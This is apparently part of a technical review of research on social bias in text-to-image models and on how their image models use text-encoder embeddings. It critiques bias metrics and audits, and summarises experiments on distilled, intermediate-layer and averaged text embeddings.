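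Their measurements provide stronger evidence of a difference between the systems than of its cause. The LLM-based systems scored higher in the main test, but the score also rises when a system produces repetitive images, and removing the system prompt hardly changed the score. Other audits found strong stereotypes in systems with and without LLMs.

### Six systems and 1,024 prompts

The benchmark has 256 prompts at each of four levels of complexity. For one occupation, they are:

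- "an accountant"
- "male accountant"
- "a male accountant is preparing financial reports"
- a long paragraph that an LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote from "an accountant"

The attribute added at the second and third levels can be a gender, age, ethnicity or body type. Each system generated ten images per prompt, using the same ten random seeds throughout. A vision-language model, Llama 3.2 11B, then judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the main person. Park and colleagues did not score any of these that the prompt stated.

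The study compared two LLM-based systems, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, with two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. The LLM-based systems were more skewed overall and followed the prompt more closely at every level.

Park and colleagues repeated the scoring with another judge, InternVL3. The table gives these results, averaged over the four attributes, on a scale from 0 (every group equally common) to 1 (everyone in the same group).

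| System | Text encoders | Occupation only | LLM-written paragraph | All four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.823 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.756 | 0.841 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.842 |
| SANA1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.862 |
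| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

The two LLM-based systems have the highest scores, but the margin is small. SANA1.5 scores 0.020 higher overall than FLUX.1 Kontext, which scores 0.017 higher than FLUX.1-dev, another version of the same system. The gaps also depend on the judge. For the LLM-written paragraphs, Llama 3.2 gave Qwen-Image 0.940 and SANA1.5 0.848, while InternVL3 gave them almost equal scores.

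Rewriting the prompt also had a large effect, raising the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 0.756 to 0.841, almost the level of Qwen-Image with plain prompts. The score rose because the rewriter added details such as age and gender. Qwen2.5-7B turned "an agricultural scientist" into a middle-aged man with a beard and glasses, and "an aircraft mechanic" into another middle-aged man. A system that follows these rewritten prompts faithfully will draw a middle-aged man every time, whichever text encoder it has.

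Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.948 between alignment and bias across prompt levels, and suggest a trade-off between alignment and fairness. But longer prompts can produce this correlation without a trade-off. They add details that can be matched to the image, which affects CLIP score, the measure of alignment here, and they leave less for the system to vary. The correlation is therefore little evidence of what happens when developers improve the text encoder and the prompts stay the same.

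### A score that rises with repetition

For an attribute $k$ with $N_k$ groups, the score is

$$\text{Bias}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k}\frac{\lVert p_{i,k} - u_k \rVert_2}{\sqrt{1 - 1/N_k}}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of prompts that leave the attribute open, $p_{i,k}$ is the share of each group among the ten images for prompt $i$, and $u_k$ is an even split. With two genders and $m$ men among the ten images, each prompt contributes

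$$\left|\frac{2m}{10} - 1\right|$$

Five men and five women give 0, seven and three give 0.4, and ten men or ten women give 1.

Even a perfectly fair generator, one that picks each person's gender by tossing a coin, would average about 0.25 rather than 0. It would produce exactly five men and five women for only about a quarter of the prompts. The other prompts would have uneven splits by chance, and these don't cancel out because the formula gives the same score whether men or women are the majority. The average would fall to about 0.04 with 500 images per occupation, the number *LightFair* used in one of its tests.

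The study uses the same number of images per prompt for every system, so this floor doesn't favour any of them. The more serious problem is at the top of the scale, as four hypothetical generators show.

| Invented generator | Men over all occupations | Expected gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every image | 50% | 0.25 |
| Draws 70% men for every occupation | 70% | 0.42 |
| Tosses one coin per occupation and draws that gender ten times | 50% | 1 |
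| Draws only men for half of the occupations and only women for the rest, as stereotypes suggest | 50% | 1 |

The last two generators get the same score, but only the last one follows stereotypes. If the experiment were repeated many times with new coins, the third would draw female surgeons as often as male ones. It has no association between gender and occupation, but very little variety.

A system that matched reality would also score above 0. If nine in ten people in an occupation are women and the generator reproduces that share, it scores about 0.80. An even split may be a reasonable goal for gender but is a strange one for age. Age had the highest scores in the study, which Park and colleagues attribute to occupation prompts naturally producing adults.

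The number of gender groups used in the score is somewhat uncertain. The judge could answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown", but the study's discussion of its limitations describes the gender evaluation as binary. If "Unknown" counted as a third group, five men and five women would score 0.5 instead of 0. The conversions below assume two groups.

Some of the difference between systems seems to come from repetition. Park and colleagues measured how similar the images for one prompt are, using two measures that compare whole images. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. The table gives the results for the plain occupation prompts.

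| System | CLIP similarity (higher means more alike) | LPIPS (lower means more alike) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.808 | 0.519 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.823 | 0.515 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.844 | 0.440 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.819 | 0.382 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.871 | 0.454 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.895 | 0.409 |

The LLM-based systems produce the least varied images by CLIP similarity. FLUX.1 Kontext is the least varied by LPIPS, although Park and colleagues describe Qwen-Image as the least varied by both measures. SANA1.5 looks more varied than either version of FLUX.1 by LPIPS, so repetition may explain less of SANA1.5's score than of Qwen-Image's.

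A system that repeatedly generates the same office and the same suit will probably generate similar people too. The LLM encoder could cause this repetition, but so could strong guidance or tuning towards images that people prefer. To distinguish repetition from stereotyping, a study needs to measure which gender appears more often for each occupation, as well as how uneven the split is.

### How much the system prompt contributes

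Park and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that system prompts introduce bias before the image model runs. First, they had SANA1.5's encoder, Gemma 2, write out the enhanced description that its system prompt calls for. They collected ten texts per prompt and compared them with the ten images. For "a farmer", all ten texts used male words and all ten images showed men. The majority gender in the texts matched that in the images for 64% of the plain occupation prompts. Agreement was 55% when the prompt stated an attribute and 53% when it also described an activity.

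The 64% agreement is hard to judge without knowing how much to expect by chance. If 70% of occupations leaned male in the text and 70% leaned male in the images, the two would agree 58% of the time even if they were unrelated. The real chance level could be lower, because some texts may not favour either gender. Even agreement well above chance wouldn't show that the text bias caused the image bias, since Gemma 2 and the image model could have learned the same stereotype from different data. Park and colleagues could not run this test on Qwen-Image, because its encoder tended to respond that the picture was blank.

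The second test compares Gemma 2 with and without the system prompt. For each of the 256 occupations, the model chose between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, labelled A and B. Its gender preference was

$$B(o) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p(\text{male option}) - p(\text{female option})\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of wordings of the question. Randomising which gender came first prevented a preference for the letter A from looking like a preference for men. Without the system prompt, 27% of the male-leaning occupations and 36% of the female-leaning ones became neutral. This is good evidence that the instruction affects the model's choices, but answering a question about gender is a different task from encoding "a farmer" for an image model.

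The third test measures whether an occupation's text embedding is closer to the average embedding for words like "man" and "he" or to the average for words like "woman" and "she". The gap between the two similarities was smaller without the system prompt. But a fixed instruction can change how far apart all of the vectors are, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a weaker association.

The most direct test is to generate the images without the system prompt. The table gives the main judge's scores, averaged over all four prompt levels. FairPro is Park and colleagues' method for reducing bias.

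| Bias score | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Appearance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA1.5, default | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.876 |
| SANA1.5, no system prompt | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| SANA1.5, FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-Image, default | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image, no system prompt | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
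| Qwen-Image, FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.859 | 0.844 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the average score by only 0.009 for SANA1.5 and 0.012 for Qwen-Image. SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly, although Park and colleagues based their explanation on gender.

On plain occupation prompts, removing the system prompt lowered Qwen-Image's InternVL3 score from 0.848 to 0.844 and SANA1.5's from 0.845 to 0.832. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.756, so removing it closed about 5% of Qwen-Image's gap to Stable Diffusion and about 14% of SANA1.5's.

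Given these figures, the system prompt is probably not the main reason for the difference. A fairer test would be to train two copies of a system, one with the instruction and one without.

### What FairPro achieves

FairPro replaces the fixed system prompt with one that the system's own language model writes for each request. The model must first identify stereotypes the request might trigger, then write an instruction that avoids them. For "an accountant", Qwen-Image's encoder wrote that people often picture accountants as male and middle-aged or older, then produced an instruction to describe a person in accounting while representing different genders, ages and ethnic backgrounds.

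The improvement leaves most of the skew in place. SANA1.5's gender score fell from 0.906 to 0.771, and Qwen-Image's from 0.925 to 0.816. For an average prompt, this means the more common gender appeared in about 89% of SANA1.5's images instead of 95%, and in about 91% of Qwen-Image's instead of 96%. The age score barely changed in either system.

On 100 prompts from TIBET, an older benchmark, FairPro also reduced bias from 0.823 to 0.777 for SANA1.5 and from 0.847 to 0.821 for Qwen-Image.

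Tests with parts of the method removed show that a general request for fairness isn't enough. The table gives the average bias scores for plain occupation prompts.

| Instruction | SANA1.5 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Fair instruction, written without seeing the request or considering stereotypes | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| Written without seeing the request | 0.842 | 0.849 |
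| Written without reasoning step by step | 0.816 | 0.823 |
| FairPro in two calls | 0.791 | 0.801 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 |

Park and colleagues say the general fairness instruction reduced bias minimally, but in these results it increased bias in both systems. The language model's instructions helped much only when it was given the occupation. This suggests that it helped to name the specific stereotype, or at least to describe the particular person in a new way.

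They also had the language model rewrite the user's prompt while keeping the default system prompt. "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which asks for variety in the setting rather than the person. The bias score rose slightly for SANA1.5, from 0.857 to 0.862, and fell from 0.859 to 0.850 for Qwen-Image. This is evidence only against that way of rewriting, since a rewriter that varied the gender from image to image could easily even out the split.

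FairPro also made the images less alike. On plain occupation prompts, the CLIP similarity between images fell from 0.871 to 0.744 for SANA1.5 and from 0.895 to 0.856 for Qwen-Image. The new instructions may therefore vary the whole picture, not only gender and ethnicity.

SANA1.5's CLIP alignment score fell slightly on these prompts, from 0.275 to 0.262, while Qwen-Image's stayed at 0.277. Pictures with a lower score may still match the prompt just as well, because CLIP can score stereotyped pictures of doctors and nurses higher than equally accurate pictures without the stereotype.

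As with *LightFair*'s correction of CLIP, FairPro's success doesn't show that the part it changed had caused the bias.

### Hospital professions in six systems

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of people in five hospital professions. Their study is narrower than Park and colleagues' benchmark, but it shows which gender each system generates more often. They used 100 images for each combination of profession and wording, 15,000 in total, and classified all of them by eye. When an image showed nobody, or both a man and a woman, they generated a replacement.

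The table gives the number of men in 100 images for prompts ending in "portrait of a surgeon", or the same phrase with another profession, with no adjective before "portrait". The last column gives the largest change in that number for any profession when "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" was added.

| System | Text encoders | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse | Largest change, in points |
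|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | two CLIPs | 97 | 84 | 82 | 100 | 0 | 62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | two CLIPs and T5 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 98 | 0 | 73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 90 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 0 | 62 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | two CLIPs, T5 and Llama 3.1 | 99 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 57 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL and a small ByT5 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 26 |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 33 |

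All six systems drew every nurse as a woman. SDXL, which encodes text only with CLIP, also drew every surgeon as a man, so a system doesn't need an LLM to produce extreme stereotypes.

Applying Park and colleagues' gender score to these counts gives 1.00 for Qwen-Image, 0.99 for HunyuanImage, 0.90 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.88 for HiDream, 0.85 for SDXL and 0.80 for FLUX.1. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage, which rely mainly on Qwen2.5-VL, are again the most uniform. But Stable Diffusion 3.5, the least skewed system in Park and colleagues' comparison, scores higher here than HiDream, which has an LLM among its encoders. Five professions are too few for a reliable ranking.

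FLUX.1 drew women in 83 of 100 pictures of surgeons and 96 of 100 pictures of paramedics. The score counts both results as bias because they are far from an even split, but the result for surgeons goes against the stereotype. Women make up about 17% of surgeons in the UK, according to figures that Vandewiele and colleagues cite.

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use T5-XXL and the smaller CLIP encoder, yet they differ by 81 points for surgeons. A system's encoders are therefore not enough to predict what it will draw. The difference could come from the training images, later tuning or how the encoders connect to the image model. FLUX.1, for example, takes its token vectors only from T5.

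The effect of adjectives gives a more interesting hint about encoders. "Corporate" tended to produce more men and "beautiful" more women. With FLUX.1, the share of men among surgeons was 67% for a corporate portrait and 5% for a beautiful one. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share among paramedics fell from 94% to 21%. Qwen-Image's results hardly changed, except that "beautiful" reduced its share of male paramedics from 100% to 67%.

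In "a beautiful portrait of a surgeon", the adjective describes the portrait. An encoder that captures this would make the image model less likely to change the surgeon. CLIP is poor at linking adjectives to the right nouns, and all four systems that use it shifted in gender by at least 57 points in at least one profession, while neither of the systems without it shifted by more than 33 in any. Encoders that link adjectives to nouns more accurately could therefore make a system's default gender harder to shift by accident.

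But at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage start at or near 100% men in four professions, so a word that makes men more likely can raise that share little or not at all. A word that makes women more likely might have to be very strong before any women appear in 100 images. The data can't distinguish this ceiling effect from a real difference in how the encoders process the phrase.

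High guidance probably doesn't explain Qwen-Image's uniformity. Vandewiele and colleagues ran it with a guidance weight of 2.5, compared with 4.0 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 8.0 for SDXL, yet it was the most uniform of the three systems. The same weight may have different effects in different systems, though.

### Everyday activities and unusual settings

The group that had annotated LAION-400M also carried out a much larger audit of generated images, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). They gave five systems 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt from each system. The systems were two versions of FLUX.1, two of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and one of Stable Diffusion 3, all of which use CLIP and T5.

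They cut each detected person out of the image before a vision-language model classified the person's gender, so that a background such as a kitchen or a garage would be less likely to affect the result. They excluded images without a recognisable man or woman and those showing both, which left about 2.29 million images.

Women appeared in about 88% of the images for prompts about baby care, 3% of those about mowing and 8% of those about cars. Men were also more common in the images for most places. Among places, women were most common in the images for prompts about schools, at 68%. These CLIP and T5 systems therefore had strong gender associations well beyond occupations.

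Girrbach and colleagues found that the five systems had similar gender ratios overall. Shared encoders or shared image data could explain this equally well. Systems with similar overall ratios can still differ greatly on individual prompts, as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 do in their images of surgeons. The study included no LLM-based system, so it provides a baseline for the older designs but doesn't show whether the newer ones are more stereotyped.

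In *ContextBias* (August 2026), Kolli, Emami and colleagues compared Qwen-Image with three older systems. They generated 66,240 images of 92 roles, using prompts with no setting, with a setting and activity that fit the role, or with a setting and activity unrelated to it. GPT-5-mini labelled 30 attributes of each image, from gender to camera angle.

The table shows some of the roles they selected to illustrate stable associations. Each figure combines all three kinds of setting.

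| Share of images | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, male | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Mechanic, male | 99% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Politician, male | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dancer, female | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Nurse, female | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

SDXL, which uses only CLIP, and Qwen-Image, which uses only a vision-language model, give almost the same results on these roles. The table shows selected examples of strong associations, so we can't use it to judge whether the systems are equally stereotyped on average. But it does show that some stereotypes were already so strong with CLIP that a new encoder could not make them stronger.

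FLUX.1 depicts politicians, carpenters and mechanics as men, which also makes its female surgeons more puzzling. Prompt wording may contribute to the difference, since Vandewiele and colleagues asked for high-quality portraits and Kolli and colleagues asked for simple photos. The difference may also be specific to hospitals.

Kolli and colleagues also tested whether rewording a prompt changed the results. About 93% of the pairs of a role and a label, such as "baker" and "apron", showed no significant change, and the figure was nearly the same for all four systems. This seems to conflict with Vandewiele and colleagues' finding that Qwen-Image is much less sensitive to wording than the others.

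The two results are compatible because Kolli and colleagues changed the phrasing, the place and the activity, while "beautiful" and "corporate" have gender associations of their own. Most labels in the 93% figure are also very rare, with an average prevalence of 1.2%. A label that appears in one image out of a hundred will rarely show a statistically significant change, so the overall figure is weak evidence about gender.

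Their measure of concentration has another use, which is to separate repetition within a role from a default shared by all roles. For an attribute with label distribution $p$ over $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible labels, it is

$$BI = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $H$ is entropy. A value of 0 means all labels are equally common, and 1 means only one appears. Kolli and colleagues calculated it for each role separately and for all roles pooled together. A system that draws only male carpenters and only female dancers has a gender concentration of 1 within each of those roles but 0 when the two are pooled in equal numbers.

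Across all attributes, unrelated settings raised the pooled value from 0.452 to 0.499 but lowered the average within roles from 0.724 to 0.694. People in different roles became more alike, but the images for any one role became no more uniform. Park and colleagues' score works within single prompts, so it can't detect increased similarity between roles. Kolli and colleagues caution that concentration doesn't necessarily indicate harm, since a high value may reflect what people in a job usually wear.

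### The missing encoder swap

Encoder type is closely tied to a system's age in these comparisons. According to a leaderboard that Vandewiele and colleagues reproduce, SDXL came out in July 2023, FLUX.1 in August 2024 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in October 2024. HiDream, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1 followed between April and September 2025. Over that period developers also changed their image collections, captions and tuning methods, and any of these changes could make the people in generated images more uniform.

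The systems also differ in image model size, though Park and colleagues' results don't suggest that larger models are always more skewed. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored slightly lower than Medium with both judges. Working out what each change contributes would take many more pairs like this, differing in one respect at a time.

No published experiment seems to have swapped the text encoder, retrained the image model on the same data and then measured demographic associations. The closest studies, *LightFair* and Sambandham and Schön's work on steering FLUX.1, change CLIP's output in already trained systems and don't compare CLIP with T5 or an LLM.

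Swapping the encoder could also show whether an LLM encoder makes images more repetitive, which is unclear from existing audits. Researchers would need to compare the share of women in the generated images for each occupation with the share in the training images. If the new encoder moved female-dominated occupations towards 100% women and male-dominated ones towards 0%, it would be strengthening the associations in the data. If it moved occupations to either extreme regardless of the training images, the problem would be a loss of variety.

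## 2024–2026: What the image model takes from the text embeddings

A text encoder can affect a picture only through information that the image model uses. From 2024 onwards, researchers studied this information by giving trained image models altered text embeddings. Some embeddings came from an encoder's middle layers, some came from much smaller encoders, and some lacked the influence of the surrounding sentence. Some diffusion transformers needed little beyond the meaning and order of the words. U-Nets seemed to need much more, though the reason is less clear. These studies measured fidelity and image quality, so any conclusions drawn from them about inherited associations are inferences.

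### Pictures from the middle of the encoder

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied how a text encoder builds up its description of a prompt. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and used the unchanged image model to generate a picture from them. Repeating this at every fourth layer gave a series of pictures for each prompt. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP, and DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5-XXL.

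In images generated from individual layers of T5, "a cow" was correct by layer 8 of 24, "a yellow dolphin" at layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" only at the last layer. Images from earlier layers often showed the right objects in the wrong relation. For "a cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and the one from layer 20 showed the clouds as frosting.

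CLIP and T5 differed in which object appeared at an earlier layer. Toker and colleagues examined captions with two nouns, one of which depends grammatically on the other, as "cloud" depends on "cake" in the example above. With T5, the governing noun tended to appear earlier, whether it came first in the caption (51% of cases, against 34% for the other noun) or second (52% against 36%). With CLIP, the noun that came first in the caption tended to appear earlier regardless of grammar, in 58% and 55% of cases. Each group had only about 40 captions.

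Toker and colleagues suggest that training on text may have made T5 more sensitive to syntax. Another possible reason is CLIP's causal attention, which lets the first noun influence the second but not the reverse.

For rare animals, T5's pictures first showed an unspecified animal, then a mammal, and then the right species, whereas CLIP's first meaningful picture already resembled the final one.

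These pictures show what the image model can use from a layer, which may be less than the layer contains. Neither image model was trained on intermediate vectors. When Nvidia trained image models on the output of single LLM layers, a middle layer worked better than the last.

Some failures seem to come from learned associations. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. The encoder may have linked the two words, or the image model may have reproduced the bears in its training images.

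### How far T5 can shrink

In *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether FLUX.1 needs an encoder as large as T5-XXL. They used distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. The simplest approach, training the student to produce the same embeddings as T5-XXL, worked badly. One student gave "rat", "cat" and "man" the same embedding.

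They had more success comparing the image model's reactions. FLUX.1's frozen image model receives the same noisy latent twice, once with each encoder's vectors, and training reduces the difference between its two predictions:

$$L = \lVert \mu_\theta(z_t, t, f_S(u)) - \mu_\theta(z_t, t, f_T(u)) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_S$ is the student, $f_T$ is T5-XXL and $\mu_\theta$ is the image model's prediction. The latent then moves one step along the path that T5-XXL's vectors produce, and the comparison repeats. This training method needs prompts but no images. The student's vectors can be quite different from T5-XXL's, as long as the image model responds to them in the same way.

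The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench and the share of test images that contain the requested word. The T5 sizes include both the encoder and decoder, although FLUX.1 uses only the encoder.

| Encoder in FLUX.1 | Size | Colour | Shape | 2D position | Counting | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 79.1 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 61.1 | 59.3% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 77.8 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 58.4 | 57.7% |
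| T5-Base | 220 million | 73.4 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 42.4% |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 72.6 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 53.5 | 12.0% |

T5-Base is 50 times smaller than T5-XXL but scored only a few points lower on colour, position and counting. In a small user study, participants saw no difference in how well the images matched the prompt in 83% of judgements. The shape score fell by almost a quarter, so Wang, Liu and colleagues are too generous on shape when they conclude that T5-Base retains T5-XXL's semantic understanding. The ability to produce written text in images declined most, and T5-Small could hardly do it.

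The test prompts also closely resembled the training prompts. T5-Base averaged 3% on written text when trained only on prompts chosen for attractive images, and 49% when training included prompts that ask for text. So a student may not learn abilities that its training prompts don't exercise.

FLUX.1's image model had already learned from T5-XXL's vectors, and it was used to guide each student's training. Training FLUX.1 with T5-Base from the start might therefore not have given the same result. In the Imagen experiments, where every image model was trained with its own encoder, larger versions of T5 did better.

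### Averaging out the rest of the sentence

*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, from June 2026, keeps the encoder but removes what each vector conveys about the rest of the prompt. It replaces the vector for a word with the average of that word's vectors in unrelated sentences. In its most complete version, the word must also be at the same position in those sentences:

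$$\bar{f}(w, i) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} f(s)_i$$

Here $S$ is a set of sentences with the word $w$ at position $i$, and $f(s)_i$ is the encoder's vector at that position. The sentences come mainly from two collections of image captions. If a token occurs in fewer than ten of these sentences, an LLM writes more.

The paper compares three versions of this procedure, which differ in what they preserve:

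- **Tokens.** Each token gets an average over sentences that contain it anywhere. If a tokenizer splits "housework" and "workhouse" into "house" and "work", the two words become indistinguishable.
- **Words.** The tokens of a split word get averages only over sentences containing that whole word. This matters often, because T5 splits about 32% of the words in COCO captions.
- **Words with position.** The word must also occupy the same position as in the prompt.

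The prompts "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" contain the same seven words. If the vectors don't encode word positions, both prompts give the same collection of vectors, so the image model can't distinguish them. Adding positions changes the vector for "white", which is the second word in one prompt and the sixth in the other. No single vector indicates which box is white, but the image model can infer it from the word order.

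This relies on the encoder leaving a trace of each token's position in its vector. To check, the paper compared 230,000 token vectors with the average vector for each position. For all three encoders tested, the closest average matched the token's exact position in most cases.

The paper tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and a four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 that uses Qwen3. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared each picture with one generated from the ordinary embeddings and judged whether either matched the prompt significantly better. The first three columns of numbers give the share of comparisons in which the averaged vectors did no worse than the ordinary embeddings. The last column gives the share in which the ordinary embeddings did no worse than words with position.

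| Judged no worse | Tokens | Words | Words with position | Ordinary embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, DrawBench | 42% | 59% | 63% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, GenEval | 44% | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, COCO | 46% | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| FLUX.1, DrawBench | 39% | 41% | 56% | 79% |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 53% | 59% | 74% | 82% |
| FLUX.1, COCO | 55% | 57% | 65% | 82% |
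| FLUX.2, DrawBench | 31% | 41% | 54% | 85% |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 33% | 44% | 67% | 97% |
| FLUX.2, COCO | 43% | 57% | 67% | 91% |

With positions, the averaged vectors reached about 65% or more in six of the nine settings, while ordinary embeddings reached 70–90% in most settings. This is impressive for vectors that carry nothing specific to the rest of the prompt, but all three results on DrawBench, which has harder prompts, were below 65%.

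A tie could also mean that both pictures were poor, so a weak system can score well here because averaging can't make its pictures much worse. The judge's clear preferences are more informative. On GenEval, it preferred Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from the ordinary embeddings 31% of the time and those from the averaged embeddings 27% of the time. For FLUX.2, the figures were 33% and 3%.

In a user study, 25 people saw fewer differences than Gemma-3 detected. They found no significant advantage for either type of embedding on 63% of 30 DrawBench prompts and 60% of 30 GenEval prompts. Otherwise, they preferred the ordinary embeddings, by 20% to 16% on DrawBench and 25% to 14% on GenEval.

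### Where the averaged vectors fall short

The three systems differ under GenEval's own object-based scoring. Each entry gives the score with ordinary embeddings, then the score with averaged words and positions.

| GenEval | Two objects | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 → 77.5 | 27.8 → 23.8 | 52.0 → 49.8 | 66.0 → 63.9 |
| FLUX.1 | 90.4 → 88.8 | 31.6 → 36.3 | 54.8 → 55.1 | 70.4 → 70.7 |
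| FLUX.2 | 92.7 → 58.9 | 62.4 → 55.8 | 66.8 → 49.5 | 82.3 → 71.3 |

*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* describes the averaged vectors as performing on par with the full ones. This is true of FLUX.1 and nearly true of Stable Diffusion 3, but FLUX.2 lost 11 points overall and 34 on prompts with two objects, almost eliminating its lead over FLUX.1.

FLUX.2 is also the only one of the three with an LLM as its encoder, so its image model may have learned to use the LLM's richer context. For example, the LLM's vector for the last word can summarise everything before it, and averaging would erase the first object from that summary. But FLUX.2 kept most of its advantage in positioning objects, so its better composition can't all come from context in the text embeddings.

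Written text was the weakest DrawBench category, and FLUX.2 scored 24% on it, lower than Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Written text also declined the most when Stable Diffusion 3 ran without T5 and when FLUX.1 used a smaller T5. The evidence that the image model needs a strong encoder is therefore most consistent for written text.

Long prompts were also difficult. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 408 words according to the paper, the averaged vectors did no worse in 47.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 3, 57.0% for FLUX.1 and 41.5% for FLUX.2. Without positions, the figures were only 14–19%, because the same few hundred words can describe many different scenes.

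### Why U-Nets fail

Averaged words with positions failed almost completely in two older systems that use U-Nets as their image models. On DrawBench, they matched or beat the ordinary embeddings in only 4% of comparisons for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The paper concludes that U-Nets depend heavily on the text encoder to interpret language, whereas diffusion transformers do much of the interpretation themselves.

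The pictures bore no relation to the prompts and looked as though they came from a similar distribution, so the U-Nets apparently couldn't use even the meanings of individual words. Losing the context of the sentence can't easily explain this, because a system that only mixed up which colour belonged to which object would still draw the objects.

One possible reason is that averaged vectors differ from those the image model was trained on. Suppose a word's vector has a fixed part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 4 that depends on the sentence. The word's vector in any one sentence then has length 5. Averaging over many unrelated sentences nearly cancels the sentence-dependent parts, leaving a vector of length about 3.

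An easy test would be to take each word's vector from a single unrelated sentence. The vectors would still come from the wrong contexts, but each would be one that the encoder produces. If SDXL worked with these vectors, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation for its failure. With FLUX.1, varying the number of sentences made no perceptible difference to the meaning of the pictures.

The end-of-text token is another possible cause. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-of-text vectors between pairs of prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair". The objects in the pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vector more than the prompt that supplied the words. Averaging that vector over unrelated sentences would remove all information about the prompt from it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL have only CLIP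 encoders, so no T5 or Qwen vectors would make up for the loss.

In the paper's fairest comparison, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer both used T5-XXL. Each had 30 million parameters, and both were trained on 10,000 tiny pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". The transformer did at least as well with averaged vectors as with ordinary ones in 67.56% of comparisons, and the U-Net did so in 26.27%.

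This rules out the choice of encoder as the whole explanation, but unfamiliarity with the changed vectors could still explain the difference. Both networks trained on ordinary T5 vectors for only 288 different prompts, and the U-Net may have been more sensitive to the change. The transformer's score is also less impressive than it looks, because the only relations were left and right. A network that drew the correct shapes and colours but chose sides at random would be right half the time. Training a new U-Net on averaged vectors would show whether it can work out a sentence's meaning from word order.

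Joint attention may also give Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 an advantage. It updates the text vectors in every block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes, so it could rebuild some of the context that averaging removed.

*Padding Tone* (2025) provides evidence that FLUX.1 builds up information in its text vectors. Its T5 encoder puts almost nothing about the prompt into the padding tokens, but the image model adds information to them during generation. To isolate this information, the paper replaced the vectors for the prompt's words before every attention block and left the padding alone. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the normal ones, compared with 0.46 when it replaced the padding too. For a prompt about a raccoon in a cosy living room, the padding preserved the cosy style but not the requested scene.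 SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2 ignored padding tokens.

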